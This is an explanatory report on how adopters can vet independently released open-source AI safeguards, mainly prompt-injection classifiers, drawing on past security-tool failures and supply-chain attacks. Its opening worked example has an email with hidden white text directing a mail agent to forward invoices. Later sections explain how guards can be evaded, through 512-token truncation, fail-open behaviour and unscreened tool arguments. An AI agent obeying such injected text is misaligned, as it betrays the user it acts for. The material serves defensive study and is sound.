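# Vetting independently built open-source AI safeguards before others depend on them

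## What independent safeguards are and how others come to depend on them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions to take on someone's behalf, such as opening web pages, reading mail, running commands and sending messages. A safeguard is software or a model placed around such a system to detect or block harmful inputs, outputs or actions. Many safeguards are safety classifiers, trained models that give each input a score or a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". Large AI companies build classifiers for their own products. Individuals and very small firms also build them and give them away, often on Hugging Face, a model hub, which is a website where anyone can publish and download models. The person or small team that publishes a safeguard is its releaser, and whoever builds it into another system is an adopter.

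Much of this independent work deals with prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material an AI system will read so that the system will follow them. The attack works because an agent receives its owner's request and the contents of a stranger's web page as one stream of text, and may mistake a command in the page for one from its owner.

### One email through an agent

Suppose a freelancer asks an agent to summarise the morning's mail and answer anything about invoices. One message looks like a supplier's reminder but has an instruction at the bottom, in white text on a white background, to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The freelancer has installed Agent Guard, a free prompt-injection guard by a single developer who uses the name dannyliv. According to its PyPI listing, *Agent Guard Plugins*, adding it to an agent takes three lines of code.

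The guard can score the freelancer's own request first, since users are sometimes the attackers. That request passes. The agent then calls its mail tool, which returns the text of the email. Before the language model receives that text, the classifier splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a number, z, for how much it resembles an injection. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts z to a score between 0 and 1, so a z of −3 becomes 0.05, 0.5 becomes 0.62 and 2 becomes 0.88.

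Someone has to set a threshold, the score above which the classifier flags an input. Agent Guard ships with two thresholds. Its basic function flags anything above 0.4, while the layer that acts on web pages and tool results blocks at 0.85 or higher, because the developer considers blocking more disruptive than flagging. That layer stops an email that scores 0.88 from reaching the language model but lets through one that scores 0.62, even though 0.62 is high enough to be flagged.

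Suppose the injection gets through and the model obeys it by proposing a tool call that emails files to a given address. Agent Guard also screens the call's arguments before the tool runs, but a covering line such as "invoices attached, as discussed" looks nothing like an injection, and the guard skips file paths by design. Armorer Labs, another small releaser, explains the difficulty well in *Feedback wanted*, a post asking for advice, where it writes that a phrase can be harmless in a retrieved document but risky as an argument to a tool that sends email, so perhaps a scanner should take into account where in the run the text appears.

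Where a guard screens data also depends on the agent program it is installed in. In Claude Code, Codex and Hermes, three of the agent programs that dannyliv supports, the automatic plug-in screens both the arguments and the results of a tool call. In OpenCLAW it screens only the arguments, so a freelancer who installs the plug-in there gets no automatic check on the email as it arrives.

To judge a classifier, a tester runs it on texts whose true nature is already known and counts four outcomes. A developer called astoreyai did this on 116 texts after giving an existing injection classifier some further training. The percentages in astoreyai's *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1* work out to these counts:

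| | Classifier flags it | Classifier lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 49 | 11 |
| **Harmless text** | 1 | 55 |

Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags, here 49 of 60, or 82%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 1 of 56, or just under 2%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, here 49 of 50, or 98%. The base rate is the share of all inputs that are harmful before any filtering, here 60 of 116, or slightly over half.

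Before its extra training, the same classifier caught 22 of the 60 attacks and raised no false alarms. Its precision was therefore 100%, even though it missed nearly two attacks in three. Reporting precision alone would have made this weaker version look better than the later one, so one number is never enough. Unlike the other two measures, precision also depends on the share of messages that are attacks. Hardly any inbox is half attacks, and as attacks become rarer, false alarms make up more of what the classifier flags.

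Raising the threshold reduces false positives but can lower recall. When dannyliv raised it from 0.5 to 0.7 on Agent Guard's default model, the false positive rate fell from 3.2% to 0.4%, and recall fell too. The published recall of 71.5% on one outside benchmark is for a threshold of 0.5. The guard doesn't start blocking until 0.85, where recall on that benchmark must be the same or lower, but the listing doesn't include that figure.

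### Who publishes safeguards

Some of the smallest guards are exercises. Alvi's *Prompt Injection Guard* describes a classifier from a 35-day portfolio project aimed at a job at the AI company Anthropic. Training took about 28 minutes on a free-tier class of graphics chip, the self-reported accuracy is 1.00, and the hub showed 18 downloads in a month. Publishing such work is fine, but its page on the hub has the same layout and download button as everything else there.

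Agent Guard is a more serious effort. *Agent Guard, ModernBERT-base (V3.2)*, by dannyliv, lists its weaknesses at length in its model card, the document released with a model that states its purpose, training data, test results and limits. An attacker who has the weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does) can still get nearly every attack through, and the developer admits to releasing the current version although it missed the project's own target of at most 2.5% false positives. In June 2026, the card for this one-person project showed 9,262 downloads in a month, which could come from many adopters or from a few whose servers download it repeatedly.

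A nudity detector from a small company, Falcons AI, has far more downloads than either. It sorts images into "normal" and "nsfw" (not safe for work), and its repository, *nsfw_image_detection*, listed three contributors and 18 recorded changes. In the model card, *Fine-Tuned Vision Transformer (ViT) for NSFW Image Classification*, the company reports 98% accuracy after training on about 80,000 images. The images are proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect them.

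This detector's monthly downloads have fallen to a few million, though people often still credit it with tens of millions. Middle East AI News' *UAE AI model tops 50 million monthly downloads* (2025) counted 50.8 million in the 28 days to 14 February 2025, and Cloudsmith's *Top 10 most popular LLM models on Hugging Face* (2026) gave 66.8 million for January 2026, the second-highest on Hugging Face. The model card showed 6.2 million by June 2026, and a Hugging Face listing showed 4.27 million in September 2026.

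The drop in downloads does not show that nine users in ten left. *Models Download Stats*, from Hugging Face, explains that the hub counts every request for certain small files, usually a configuration file, including requests that only check whether the file exists. A server that checks the file each time it restarts can therefore add thousands to the count, while a platform that screens a million images a day with a copy it saved two years ago adds nothing. The counters have also had faults. In a forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a user showed all-time totals shrinking in June 2026, which should be impossible, and Hugging Face staff called it a known issue. That fault was in a different counter from the monthly one, but it is another reason to treat the counts with care. The counting rules do not support the claim by Cloudsmith, which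 sells tools for managing such downloads, that download counts are the most reliable measure of real-world utility.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a useful comparison because a large laboratory built it and gave it away under similar terms. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models that differ from an ordinary classifier, which learns a fixed idea of harm from thousands of labelled examples without being given the rules behind the labels. Here the adopter writes the rules, and the model takes them as input along with the content and returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI worked on the release for months with ROOST, a group that develops open safety tools, and had companies including Discord try early versions. It also published a technical report and acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the models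 are slow and expensive to run on all content.

Few individuals could match that preparation, yet it seems to have had little effect on download counts. The model card for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* listed 59,013 monthly downloads in June 2026, and the card for the larger *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* listed 5,595 in August. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, a prompt-injection classifier, had about 4.5 million in September, so a laboratory's name does not explain the low numbers. Size may explain more. The smaller OpenAI model has 21 billion parameters, while the Falcons AI detector has about 86 million and runs quickly on cheap hardware. Meta's classifier is also a small fraction of the OpenAI model's size.

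Most releases get no such attention. Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half of all models on the hub have fewer than 200 total downloads, while the top 200 models account for 49.6% of all downloads. Disclosing more about a model's data doesn't necessarily bring it more attention, either. dannyliv names public datasets behind Agent Guard, but the nudity detector is vastly more popular even though only its makers have seen the images it was built on.

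### From a copied line to a product

A dependency is a component made by someone else that a system needs in order to work as intended. People rarely make a deliberate decision to depend on a stranger's classifier. The history of a prompt-injection model from the security company Protect AI shows how such dependence tends to develop.

Dependence on a safeguard starts with copying example code. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* includes about a dozen lines of code to load and run the classifier, which had a monthly download count of 228,378 on the hub in May 2025. Anyone who pastes that code also adopts its settings. One of them cuts off every input at 512 tokens, which is fewer than 400 words of ordinary English, and the classifier does not process the rest. The card also warns that the model handles only English and does not detect jailbreaks (attempts to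 get a model to break its safety rules), but the copied code does not include that warning.

The next step is for a framework to make the safeguard its default. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models, includes an injection checker in its experimental package. In version 0.3, the checker loads Protect AI's model unless the developer names another, so a developer can use it without ever typing Protect AI's name. It uses a threshold of 0.5 and still cuts input off at 512 tokens because, according to a comment in the code, it would otherwise fail on long prompts. LangChain's *prompt_injection_identifier* documentation page links to an older model from a different company, deepset.

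Defaults also change, and the people who change them may have an interest in doing so. The classifier first belonged to Laiyer.ai, which became part of Protect AI. A day after Protect AI published a new version, someone from its team proposed it to LangChain, which adopted it under the title *upgrade the prompt injection model*. The stated reason was good, since users had complained about false positives and the new version was more accurate. But the proposal's evidence of improvement came from Protect AI itself, and developers who updated the framework got a different classifier without choosing one.

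Other releasers have built on the Protect AI model. HikmaAI compressed it for use in security gateways, the checkpoints through which a company routes its AI traffic. astoreyai's classifier, the second of dannyliv's two models, and Vigil Guard's *VGE PromptGuard v1g* are further-trained versions of Protect AI's model. The Vigil Guard model is the core detection engine of a commercial security product, so that product's customers depend indirectly on Protect AI's work and the public datasets behind it.

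The nudity detector reached the same position more directly. Microsoft's model catalogue offers it to developers as a component. The entry, Hugging Face's *falconsai-nsfw-image-detection*, gives the request format, licence and provider (listed as Hugging Face), but not the training images or the accuracy. On Replicate, a service that runs models on its own machines, the copy from Falcons AI had been run more than 154 million times by September 2026.

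The releaser usually can't see who depends on their safeguard. A public download count doesn't include names, so someone who finds a serious flaw in their own classifier can edit the model card and publish a new version, but has no list of users to warn.

### Failure without an error message

A missed attack is harder to notice than most software failures. When a payment library breaks, it rejects cards, customers complain, and somebody fixes it within the day. But a classifier that misses an attack returns a low score, as it does for a harmless email, and the agent carries on. The adopter may learn of the miss weeks later from its consequences, or may never trace those consequences to the classifier.

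The cut at 512 tokens is a small example of a setting that replaces a visible failure with an invisible one. A long email would otherwise crash the checker, and somebody would notice. Because the text is cut, an attacker who writes 400 words of pleasantries before the hidden instruction gets a clean score based only on the pleasantries.

A guard can also stop running altogether. According to dannyliv's *Agent Guard*, the listing for the OpenCLAW plug-in, a tool call proceeds if Python is missing, the model fails to load or the check takes longer than 15 seconds. "A broken guard never wedges the agent," the developer writes. Engineers call this failing open. The choice is defensible because people tend to uninstall guards that freeze their work, and here the developer has documented it. But an adopter who never tests a guard that fails open could run it for months with no protection and see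 nothing unusual. Mozilla.ai's documentation for a wrapper around OpenAI's model, *gpt oss safeguard*, describes the opposite choice, in which the wrapper treats content as unsafe whenever it cannot read a verdict.

False alarms, by contrast, interrupt users, who then report them. Protect AI learned about false positives this way from LangChain's users. Because people can't report attacks they didn't notice, the feedback would probably push releasers toward fewer alarms and lower recall over time, although dannyliv accepted extra false positives to close a known gap.

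Having a guard may also lead people to give an agent more freedom, though no measurements support this concern so far. Someone who used to approve every outgoing message might install a classifier and stop approving them. If the number of attacks stays the same, expected harm is that number times the share the guard misses times the damage from each successful attack. astoreyai's classifier missed 11 of 60 attacks, so it cuts successful attacks to a bit under a fifth of what they would be without it. If the adopter, feeling safer, connects the agent to a bank account and a successful attack now does six times the damage, expected harm is higher than it was before the guard was installed.

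Whether adopters behave this way is an open question. The people who install guards could just as easily be the careful ones, who also keep permissions tight. Some releasers evidently see the risk. Sheltron, which publishes a compact injection detector, states in its model card that permissions must still be enforced where the agent acts, and dannyliv describes Agent Guard as one layer of defence among several.

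If the guard fails, the adopter normally bears the loss. Agent Guard, Protect AI's classifier, the Falcons AI detector and gpt-oss-safeguard all carry the Apache 2.0 licence. Under its terms, the licensor supplies the work "as is", without warranties, and users must decide whether it suits their purpose, though liability law may limit such terms. Falcons AI also includes a disclaimer encouraging users to assess whether the model suits their applications and data. These terms are fair for something free, but they leave adopters to do the checking with whatever material the releaser has published.

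That checking has to answer four questions:

1. **Is the safeguard what its releaser claims?** Even simple facts can be hard to settle. Falcons AI gives its headquarters as the United States, while Middle East AI News places the company in Ras Al Khaimah, in the United Arab Emirates.
2. **Does it work?** The releaser can publish scores on public benchmarks. Only the adopter knows what the freelancer's inbox looks like.
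3. **Has anyone else checked?** The OpenCLAW plug-in directory shows a bare "Pass" for Agent Guard under the heading "Audits". The developer's full threat analysis is in a private repository.
4. **Will anyone keep it working?** The September 2026 listing dated the nudity detector's last update to April 2025, and PyPI (2026) gives 17 May 2026 for Agent Guard's latest package. Neither date proves neglect, since a classifier can go a long time without needing a change, but neither releaser has promised adopters another update.

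## What happened when people relied on unreviewed or neglected security tools

People relied on security software written by strangers long before anyone published a prompt-injection classifier, and often nobody had answered these four questions for them. Six tools had problems between 2010 and 2026, each of a different kind. They are famous because of those problems, so they are more useful for learning how such failures happen than for estimating how often they happen.

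### Haystack: nobody outside had a copy

In June 2009, during the protests over Iran's presidential election, San Francisco programmer Austin Heap set out to help Iranians get past their government's internet censorship. Heap co-founded a non-profit, the Censorship Research Center, and Daniel Colascione wrote its program, Haystack. Existing tools let people reach blocked sites, but the censors might notice someone using them. Haystack was supposed to disguise the traffic as visits to harmless sites.

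According to VOA's *What Went Wrong With Haystack?*, the Guardian named Heap its Innovator of the Year, and as late as August 2010 Newsweek was praising Haystack as a perfect disguise for dissidents. But the technology writer Evgeny Morozov wrote in *The Great Internet Freedom Fraud* (2010) that Haystack was never available for download. When security professionals asked for a copy, Heap replied that releasing one would endanger the project.

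Haystack needed a US government licence for export to Iran, and receiving one made it look as though somebody had checked the software. Burns (2010), writing on an export-law blog, credits the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control with the licence, and Sanction Law's *Follow Up on the Haystack Issue* dates it to April 2010, while VOA credits the State Department in March. VOA considered the licence close to a seal of approval from Washington. But as Morozov explained in an interview for WNYC Studios' *Is Haystack Too Good to Be True*, the Treasury and Commerce departments had assessed whether the software could help Iran's government or damage American interests. That assessment did not establish whether Haystack would keep an Iranian user safe. Burns had only the company's own description of the encryption, and assumed from it that the encryption was fairly strong.

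In Oblomovka's *Haystack vs How The Internet Works* (2010), the digital-rights advocate Danny O'Brien recalls trying to persuade Heap in July 2009 to submit Haystack to an independent audit, but no audit followed. In September 2010 Morozov began questioning the project in public, got a copy of the program and gave it to Jacob Appelbaum, a developer of the anonymity tool Tor. Appelbaum's *Haystack redux* (2010) reports that a small group examined the program in an afternoon and concluded that Iran's government could potentially find everyone who had ever used it.

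Haystack was harder to shut down than expected. Heap told O'Brien on a Friday that the central servers would be shut off. That Sunday, O'Brien watched Appelbaum use Haystack through those servers while Heap insisted on the phone that this was impossible. Heap had once claimed 5,000 users, and Morozov later put the number of recruited testers at a few dozen. But people had been passing copies around, and nobody on the project could say who had them. O'Brien and others went public partly because they had no other way to reach those users.

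Colascione resigned within days, the advisory board disbanded, and the Haystack project ended. In the resignation message, quoted in CBS News' *Anti-Censorship Tool for Iranians Withdrawn, Security Flaws Cited*, Colascione wrote that running the test program once under controlled conditions had arguably been an acceptable risk, but that multiplying the risk by users and uses had made it a catastrophe. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, responded by advising developers and funders to define the threats a tool defends against, have the security community test it thoroughly before activists receive it, and consider joining an existing project before starting a new one.

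None of the people who exposed Haystack reported harm to any user, and O'Brien knew of no evidence that Iran had pursued users of other censorship-evading tools. But an afternoon's work was enough to discredit the program after a year of praise, so checking it earlier would have taken little effort.

### Cryptocat: two audits missed the weak keys

Cryptocat, Nadim Kobeissi's browser extension, let people hold encrypted chats without learning how encryption works, and its code was public from the start. The press presented it as a tool for activists, but Kobeissi told Caudill (2013), in *Cryptocat*, that it was only meant to be safer than services like Facebook Chat and was not safe for activists. In Cryptography Engineering's *Here come encryption apps* (2013), the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote "Oh god no" in answer to his own question about whether anyone should use it to fight an oppressive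 regime.

In November 2012 the project announced what it called its first full audit, by the German security firm Cure53. In its report, the firm thanked Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government. In *Cure53 Public Pentest Report*, Heiderich, Kotowicz and Rupp (2012) describe reading the source code and looking for flaws in how it implemented its encryption protocols, including the one for group chat. They listed 13 vulnerabilities, two of them critical. One could have let an attacker run programs on a Firefox user's computer, and the other let an intruder impersonate someone in a group chat. The developers fixed problems almost as fast as the auditors reported them.

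The auditors did not report that the group-chat keys were far too weak. The key generator was designed to take 17 numbers of 15 bits each, or 255 bits in all, but the program supplied 17 decimal digits. Each digit has only ten possible values, and because the code also cleared the three lowest bits of the key, the last digit could effectively take only two. That left 2 × 10¹⁶ possible keys, or about 2⁵⁴. A standard shortcut can find such a key in roughly the square root of that many steps, about 140 million.

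Cure53's auditors came close to finding the fault. Among their minor findings, they noted that Cryptocat's random-number function turned each random byte into one decimal digit, reducing 8 bits of randomness to 3.32. They considered this wasteful and recommended a change mainly to make the program faster. They did not notice the fault in how the group-chat key generator used those digits.

A second audit followed in January 2013. Veracode's *Cryptocat* (2013) describes a five-day test by one person and warns that this was "not considered enough for a comprehensive test". Cryptocat scored 100 out of 100. The scoring method starts at 100 and subtracts points for each flaw the tester finds, so a short test that finds nothing gives full marks. In a longer version of the report for Radio Free Asia, Veracode (2013) added that its policy for an application this important required an automated scan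 of the code, which nobody had run.

Kobeissi left out those qualifications when reporting the result. At the time, Kobeissi wanted the Tor Project to include Cryptocat in its browser. In *Integrate Cryptocat Browser Extension into Tor Browser Bundle*, Kobeissi, posting as kaepora, announced "another full audit" with no vulnerabilities and a perfect score. Someone deciding whether to depend on Cryptocat would have had to open the Veracode document to learn that the audit was not full.

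Steve Thomas, a volunteer, found the bug by reading the code. He wrote a program that could crack the keys after about a day of preparation, according to SC Magazine. Cryptocat paid a bounty for the report. In its notes for the April 2013 update, the project had said the bug "could partially weaken" group messages. Most users did not learn how serious it was until July, when Thomas published the details.

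Thomas and the project disagreed about how long the weak keys had been in use. The project counted about seven months, from version 2.0 to version 2.0.42, in a statement that zygotb (2013) reposted on a forum. Kobeissi (2013), in *cryptocat/decryptocat*, explained that Cryptocat was only "a bedroom project used by a handful of people" before version 2.0 came out in late September 2012. Thomas told users to distrust every group chat from 17 October 2011 to 15 June 2013, a period of 20 months. That period includes older kinds of key that were also too weak, and the weeks after a first repair that Thomas thought inadequate. Thomas counted 347 days for the mix-up over digits alone, in a passage quoted in The Register's *Cryptocat WIDE OPEN, new version a must*. On any of these counts, the weak keys were in use during both audits.

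Critics drew different conclusions about the audits. Caudill wrote that the 2012 test clearly wasn't a true code audit, but Cure53 had read the code, and the group-chat protocol was in scope. *DecryptoCat* (Ritter, 2013) is more convincing. Tom Ritter, who audited software for a living, estimated that a good audit takes 60 to 100 hours, compared with about 40 hours in five working days, and that even then auditors don't read every line and never find every bug. He had seen this kind of mistake before and suggested that developers write small automatic tests for their own assumptions, such as what a random key must look like. A test of that kind would have failed the first time anyone ran it.

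Kobeissi apologised unreservedly and commissioned more reviews. In 2014 the security company Least Authority audited Cryptocat with money from the Open Technology Fund (Wilcox-O'Hearn, 2014, *Least Authority Performs Security Audit for Cryptocat*). But after some initial work, Least Authority shifted its attention away from the group-chat protocol, partly because the company expected another protocol to replace it.

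### OpenSSL: used by much of the web, maintained by very few

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts connections between websites and their visitors. By 2014, the two server programs that ran most of the web usually used it. The foundation behind it received about $2,000 a year in donations, earned the rest of its income from contract work, and had one developer working on the library full time.

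At the end of 2011, a doctoral student in Germany contributed a feature to OpenSSL that lets two computers confirm that their connection is still open. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. The code did not check whether the stated length was correct. Anyone who overstated it received other contents of the server's memory, up to 64 kilobytes at a time, which could include passwords or the server's private keys. An OpenSSL developer reviewed the code but missed the flaw. OpenSSL released the feature in March 2012, and the flaw remained for two years.

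Neel Mehta of Google's security team and engineers at the Finnish firm Codenomicon found the bug independently in the spring of 2014, and Codenomicon named it Heartbleed. By then about half a million websites were exposed. Canada's tax agency reported that someone had used the bug to take the social insurance numbers of about 900 people.

Within weeks, large technology companies that had used OpenSSL for free set up and funded the Core Infrastructure Initiative through the Linux Foundation. The initiative paid for full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit. The OpenBSD developers also created LibreSSL, and Google created BoringSSL. Both are forks of OpenSSL, which means they are copies that someone else develops further.

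Heartbleed is better evidence that adopters assumed somebody else was looking after OpenSSL than that poverty caused the bug. Hardly any of the companies that depended on the library had asked who maintained it. Lack of money probably contributed, since a single full-time developer can't review much, but Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, made a similarly basic error in public code. One duplicated line stopped iPhones from properly verifying secure connections for well over a year before Apple fixed it in February 2014.

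### TrueCrypt: the developers walked away

TrueCrypt was a disk encryption program that people had downloaded tens of millions of times. Its developers never gave their names. The source code was public, but for most of the program's life nobody had published a thorough professional review of it. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, users began to wonder whether an intelligence agency had planted a backdoor.

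Matthew Green and Kenneth White raised more than $60,000 from the public to audit the disk-encryption program TrueCrypt. The security company iSEC Partners examined the Windows driver and the start-up code first. In April 2014 it reported 11 weaknesses and some sloppy programming, but no sign of a deliberate backdoor.

Six weeks later, on 28 May 2014, the developers quit and replaced their website with a warning that TrueCrypt was not secure because it "may contain unfixed security issues". They released a final version that could only decrypt, and pointed users to Microsoft's competing product. They said they were stopping because support for Windows XP had ended, an explanation few people found convincing. Users had to decide whether to keep using a program that had just done fairly well in an audit but would never receive another fix.

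The audit continued, and a second team, which included Tom Ritter, examined the encryption itself and reported in April 2015. It found several flaws, including a rare case in which the program could generate keys without enough randomness. But it again found no deliberate backdoor and no design error that would make TrueCrypt insecure in most uses.

In September 2015 James Forshaw, a researcher at Google, found two serious vulnerabilities in TrueCrypt's Windows driver, which iSEC had reviewed. An attacker who was already on the machine could use them to take full control of it, though they did not directly expose encrypted files. No TrueCrypt developer remained to fix them. Mounir Idrassi, a developer in France who had been working on a fork called VeraCrypt since 2013, fixed both there within days. People who had stayed with TrueCrypt because it had passed its audit were still exposed. A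 2016 audit of VeraCrypt by the French firm Quarkslab found eight critical vulnerabilities, some of them in code added in VeraCrypt.

### xz Utils: the new maintainer was the attacker

Almost every Linux system includes xz Utils, a set of tools for compressing files. Lasse Collin, a programmer in Finland, maintained it alone. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. The following year several accounts with almost no history complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin mentioned long-term mental health problems and reminded them that this was an unpaid hobby project. Jia Tan gradually took over much of the work and gained the right to publish releases.

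In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor. On certain Linux systems, it would have let anyone with the matching key run commands through the standard remote-login service. Part of the code that activated it was in the downloadable release but not in the public repository, so even a careful reader of the repository would have seen only part of the backdoor, and nobody compared the repository with the release.

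Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer and PostgreSQL developer, found the backdoor in xz by chance. While measuring database performance, Freund noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second too long. Freund traced the delay to xz and published the finding on 29 March 2024. The backdoored versions had reached several test and fast-moving editions of Linux, but not the stable releases that most servers run.

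Linux distributors went back to older versions within hours. Collin regained control, removed the backdoor and published a clean release in May. No one has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

In January 2024, xz showed most of the usual signs of a healthy project, including a second maintainer, regular updates and two years of competent contributions. An adopter who looked at its history then would have been reassured. The pressure on Collin is easier to recognise as a warning, but only in hindsight, because impatient users often complain to volunteers.

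### Trivy and LiteLLM: a well-kept tool turned against its users

Trivy, a free tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities, was not neglected. The security company Aqua Security develops it, and thousands of projects run it automatically whenever they build a new version of their software.

In late February 2026 an attacker exploited a badly configured automatic process and stole one of Trivy's credentials. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. According to GCVE's vulnerability record, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026), the attacker could have used a credential that still worked to steal the new ones as they appeared.

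On 19 March the attackers published a malicious release of Trivy. They also tampered with the packaged versions that projects call from their build systems. Each version has a tag, a label such as 0.34.2, and anyone with the right credentials can point an existing tag at different code. The attackers did this to 76 of 77 tags in one repository and all seven in another. In the larger repository only 0.35.0 was safe. The affected tags ran from 0.0.1 to 0.34.2, so an adopter who had vetted one of those versions months earlier and referred to it by its tag now ran code that nobody had vetted.

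The scanner kept producing normal results while the added code collected passwords and access keys. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* points out that scanners are good targets because they need to read so much of the system they check. Many AI safeguards are good targets for the same reason. An injection guard that screens incoming mail has to read the mail, and anyone who took over its releases could read it too.

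Trivy's developers noticed and removed the malicious files the same day, according to Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack via Trivy and LiteLLM*, but by then the attackers had credentials from Trivy's users. On 23 March they hijacked another security scanner, Checkmarx's KICS. On 24 March they reached LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to AI models from many companies. LiteLLM's build process used Trivy, which let the attackers publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

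LiteLLM is downloaded 3.4 million times a day, according to Trend Micro. Trend Micro says the infected versions were available for about three hours, while Kaspersky gives three hours in one place and about five in another. Three hours at the average rate would be some 425,000 downloads, although many of those would have been for older, clean versions. People who installed LiteLLM during those hours without specifying a version got the malware. The official LiteLLM container image was unaffected because it pinned each dependency to one exact version.

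As with xz, the discovery was an accident. Callum McMahon, of the company FutureSearch, was testing a code-editor plug-in that installed LiteLLM. A mistake in the malware made it launch copies of itself until machines ran out of memory. Trend Micro believes that without that mistake, the malware could have gone on stealing credentials for days or weeks.

LiteLLM's developers stopped new releases, replaced their credentials and hired outside investigators, and several projects that depended on LiteLLM blocked the bad versions the same day. The GCVE record advises users to refer to code by its full cryptographic fingerprint because, unlike a tag, it can't be moved to different code. Kaspersky reports an estimate of more than 20,000 potentially vulnerable repositories. The attackers claimed to have data from over half a million accounts, but they had an interest in exaggerating.

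### How much six famous failures can show

People rarely write about security tools that worked, so these cases don't show that small open tools usually fail or that outside review prevents failure.

A list of failed security tools can't show whether outside review prevents failures. Suppose outsiders have reviewed 100 of 1,000 tools, and 2% of both the reviewed and unreviewed tools fail badly. Eighteen unreviewed tools and two reviewed ones will fail. Nine in ten failures will then involve unreviewed tools, which will look like a strong argument for review even though it made no difference. To find out whether review helps, someone would have to count the tools that didn't fail as well, and compare reviewed and unreviewed tools that were otherwise alike.

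Openness also affects which failures become public. The Open Technology Fund had supported 30 projects at the time of the 2014 audit, and only five, including Cryptocat, had chosen to publish their audits in full, according to Computerworld. Cryptocat is a standard cautionary tale partly because its audits and code were public. Some of the other 25 projects may have had worse faults. Vendors of closed commercial products can hide faults even more easily, so a list of famous failures will tend to make open tools look worse than they are.

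What each case does support is narrower than what people tend to take from it:

| Case | What it supports | What people read into it |
|---|---|---|
| Haystack | Awards, press coverage and an export licence are not evidence of safety | Open tools are risky (Haystack's code was secret) |
| Cryptocat | Competent auditors can miss a fatal flaw in code they were asked to examine | Audits are worthless (the first one found two critical flaws) |
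| OpenSSL | A tool can have millions of users and almost no one checking it | More money would have prevented Heartbleed |
| TrueCrypt | With the source code, others can audit and continue a tool after its makers leave | A good audit makes an abandoned tool safe to keep |
| xz Utils | A long record of good work does not prove good intentions | Enough people are watching to catch the next backdoor |
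| Trivy | Attackers can use a trusted tool's own release process against its users | An old version number is a safe choice |

TrueCrypt and xz are the best evidence for openness. Outsiders could pay for an examination of TrueCrypt without help from its anonymous developers, and Idrassi could repair it after they had left. Freund could trace a half-second login delay to someone else's compression library because he could inspect the code. With a closed product, he could have done little more than report slow logins to the vendor.

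Openness let Freund investigate, but he started only because of the attackers' clumsy programming. Clumsy programming also exposed the LiteLLM malware. More careful attackers may have placed backdoors that nobody has noticed, or there may be none. We can't estimate the number from two lucky discoveries.

The harm also depends on what people would have used otherwise. Caudill argued that even with its weak keys, Cryptocat protected casual conversations better than Facebook Chat did. Someone who would have used Facebook was therefore no worse off with Cryptocat, but an activist who would otherwise have met a contact in person may have been much worse off. Likewise, a mediocre injection classifier is an improvement for someone who would otherwise have none, as long as they stay just as careful.

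Safety classifiers differ from all six tools because no one can yet read through a classifier's weights and see which attacks it will miss. Thomas, by contrast, found Cryptocat's fault by reading the code and seeing digits where there should have been larger numbers. Outsiders will mostly have to find a classifier's blind spots by running it on their own examples, which they can do if the weights are published. The code around a classifier can still have faults like Cryptocat's, and attackers can take over its releases as they took over Trivy's.

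## Checking who made the safeguard, whether the files are genuine and what it was trained on

An adopter can't find a classifier's faults by reading its weights, but can learn a good deal about their provenance, which is the record of who made them, from what materials and by what steps. It makes sense to check provenance before running any tests, because the check takes little effort and a bad result makes the tests unnecessary. The adopter first checks who released the classifier, then the files, and then the older models and data it was built from.

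### The releaser

In April 2026 OpenAI introduced Privacy Filter, a tool that finds and redacts personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). Within weeks a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter appeared on Hugging Face. Its model card matched OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The one difference was an instruction to copy the repository and run a script.

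The security company HiddenLayer analyzed the script in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The script first printed fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader. Then a function whose name suggested an integrity check turned off the security checks on its internet connection, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows machines, this installed a program that stole browser passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The command was stored outside the repository, so the attacker could change it without touching the published files. HiddenLayer told anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every password stored on it.

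The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Its best evidence is that all but ten of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two patterns. 504 names consisted of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 consisted of an adjective, a noun and four digits. HiddenLayer published no such breakdown for the downloads, but Hugging Face counts requests for files, so a script could produce that many downloads without anyone installing anything. The number of real victims may therefore be far below 244,000.

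*Learning From the Best* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the 1,000 most-downloaded models on the hub had better model cards, on average, than the 1,000 least-downloaded. But an impostor can quickly copy a good model card, as this one did. A high download count is a reason to look at a safeguard, but it doesn't help distinguish the genuine one from a copy.

The safest way to find a safeguard is through its developer's own website or code repository, because the hub's search box and trending list can lead to fakes. A lone developer may not have a website, but will usually have accounts on other services. Those accounts should link to each other, because an impostor can link to a real developer's page, as the fake Privacy Filter linked to OpenAI's, but can't make the real page link back.

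A pseudonym needn't disqualify a safeguard. Accounts that link to each other show that one person controls them, and years of activity show that the person isn't new. Neither shows good intentions, since Jia Tan contributed to xz for about two years before adding a backdoor, but a day-old account provides even less evidence. The adopter should also send the releaser a question. A sensible reply shows that somebody still reads the messages, which will matter if the adopter finds a fault.

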